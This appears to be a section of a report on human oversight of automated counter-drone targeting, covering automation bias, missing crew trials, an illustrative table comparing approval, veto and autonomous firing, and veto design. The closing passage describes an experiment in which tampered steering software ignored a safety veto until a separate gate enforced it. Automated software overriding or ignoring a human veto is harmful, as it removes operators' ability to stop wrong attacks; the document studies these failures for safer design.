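Better software can make people check less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose one program is wrong about 10 per cent of tracks and its operators miss 30 per cent of those errors, so 3 per cent of tracks end up wrong. A better program is wrong about only 2 per cent, but its operators miss 80 per cent of the errors, so 1.6 per cent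 of tracks end up wrong. The better program still gives better results, but its operators catch only 20 per cent of its errors, so a designer who counted on them to catch 70 per cent would be badly wrong.

Borghoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Hermanns and Teubner in which people short of time were less able to tell correct AI answers from faulty ones, especially when the task was complex or the AI was unreliable. But they also cite an experiment, which Borghoff helped run, in which AI assistance improved military intelligence analysts' assessments under time pressure. The assistance helped less when the information was ambiguous or contradictory, as it often is when a drone's owner is unknown.

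### No public trial with real crews

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how real counter-drone crews perform with and without automated help. Soldiers took part in the tests of Bumblebee and BLADE, but the published accounts focus on whether the equipment hit its targets and don't report how often operators approved a wrong target or overlooked a right one.

The closest work is *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, in which Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, propose six measures for such a trial. They include how long an operator takes to acknowledge an alert and to verify the target, and how stable the display stays under load. These measures would have been useful at Tower 22, where the system gave an alert but nobody assessed the track. But none of the six directly counts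 wrong approvals, and a crew that approved everything immediately would do very well on the timing measures. A trial should therefore include friendly tracks that the software has mislabelled and record how many the crew reject.

Experiments with other participants can't supply the missing evidence. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes a study in which volunteers recruited online had to name the colour of a drone that had disappeared and rate their workload as the swarm changed size. They prepared with a five-minute video and a short tutorial. Such a study can test how people cope with more objects, but its participants had no reason to fear hitting a friendly aircraft.

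### Approval, veto or neither

The machine can wait for approval, act unless vetoed, or act alone, which puts the human in, on or out of the loop respectively. The same software can serve in all three roles. At the US Naval Postgraduate School, Bullard, Ferrell and colleagues designed a decision aid that recommends a response but leaves the final authority to attack with the operator (*Counter Unmanned Aerial System Decision-Aid Logic Process (C-UAS DALP)*, 2018). They intended later versions to replace the operator's part in identifying and attacking drones. They concluded that the aid would help a single operator act faster, although they did no human-factors analysis and simulated only working sensors. Even if they are right, their conclusion supports using the software to recommend actions for approval and is little evidence for letting it act unless vetoed or act alone.

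An illustrative calculation shows how the roles differ. Software has labelled ten tracks hostile, but one is a friendly drone flying home. The operator checks tracks in random order at 5 seconds each, recognises the friendly drone half the time and never rejects a real attacker. The base has enough effectors for all ten. The table shows the average number of attackers left unengaged and of friendly drones attacked.

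| Role of the machine | 80 s left | 20 s left | 3 s left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for approval | 0 attackers missed, 0.5 friendly attacked | 5.4 missed, 0.2 friendly | 9 missed, 0 friendly |
| Acts unless vetoed | 0 missed, 0.5 friendly | 0 missed, 0.8 friendly | 0 missed, 1 friendly |
| Acts alone | 0 missed, 1 friendly | 0 missed, 1 friendly | 0 missed, 1 friendly |

With 80 seconds left, requiring the operator's approval and allowing a veto give the same result, because the operator has time to check every track. Requiring approval is then the better choice because it also protects friendly aircraft if the operator is distracted or away from the screen. With three seconds left, the veto is useless and the machine in effect acts alone. Requiring approval is no better as a defence, because it lets every attacker through.

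The choice between approval and veto is hardest with 20 seconds left, when the veto stops 5.4 more attackers on average but hits 0.6 more friendly drones, or one for every nine extra attackers stopped. That is a good trade if the friendly aircraft is a cheap quadcopter and the attackers are heading for a barracks, but a very bad one if the friendly aircraft is a helicopter with a crew. If only one of the ten tracks is an attacker and the other nine are friendly, the veto instead hits nine extra friendly drones for each extra attacker it stops.

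All these figures are based on the operator recognising the friendly drone half the time. If automation bias reduced that to one time in ten, the base would attack the friendly drone 90 per cent of the time even with 80 seconds left, whether the operator had to approve the attack or could veto it.

### Making a veto useful

A short countdown before each shot gives limited protection when the software announces many shots together. If it announces all ten shots and fires five seconds later, the operator has time to check only one track. The software could instead fire immediately only on tracks that pass a strict test, as suggested for close-in guns, and delay firing on doubtful tracks for as long as the effector's flight time allows. Each delay gives the operator longer to check the track but may leave no time for a second shot.

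The operator also needs to check the tracks in the right order. If the machine waits for approval, the operator should start with the most dangerous drone, because it will get through if it isn't checked in time. If the machine acts by default, the operator should start with the track most likely to be a friendly aircraft, especially one that might have people aboard. The programs by Palmas and by Pandey and Muniraj rank tracks only by danger. In the example with 20 seconds left, a ranking that always put the friendly drone among the first four tracks would reduce the chance of attacking it from 80 to 50 per cent, even if the operator worked no faster.

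Finally, a veto has to work even if the software it is meant to stop has failed. Borghoff and colleagues tested this with an automatic safety board that vetoed dangerous flight commands. They tampered with a drone's steering program so that the program flew the drone towards a building and ignored the veto. When the steering program itself had to carry out the veto, the drone hit the building in all ten runs. When a separate gate between the program and the autopilot enforced the veto, the drone stopped about six metres short every time. A stop button that only sends a message to the targeting software has the same weakness as the first design, because failed software may not act on the message.
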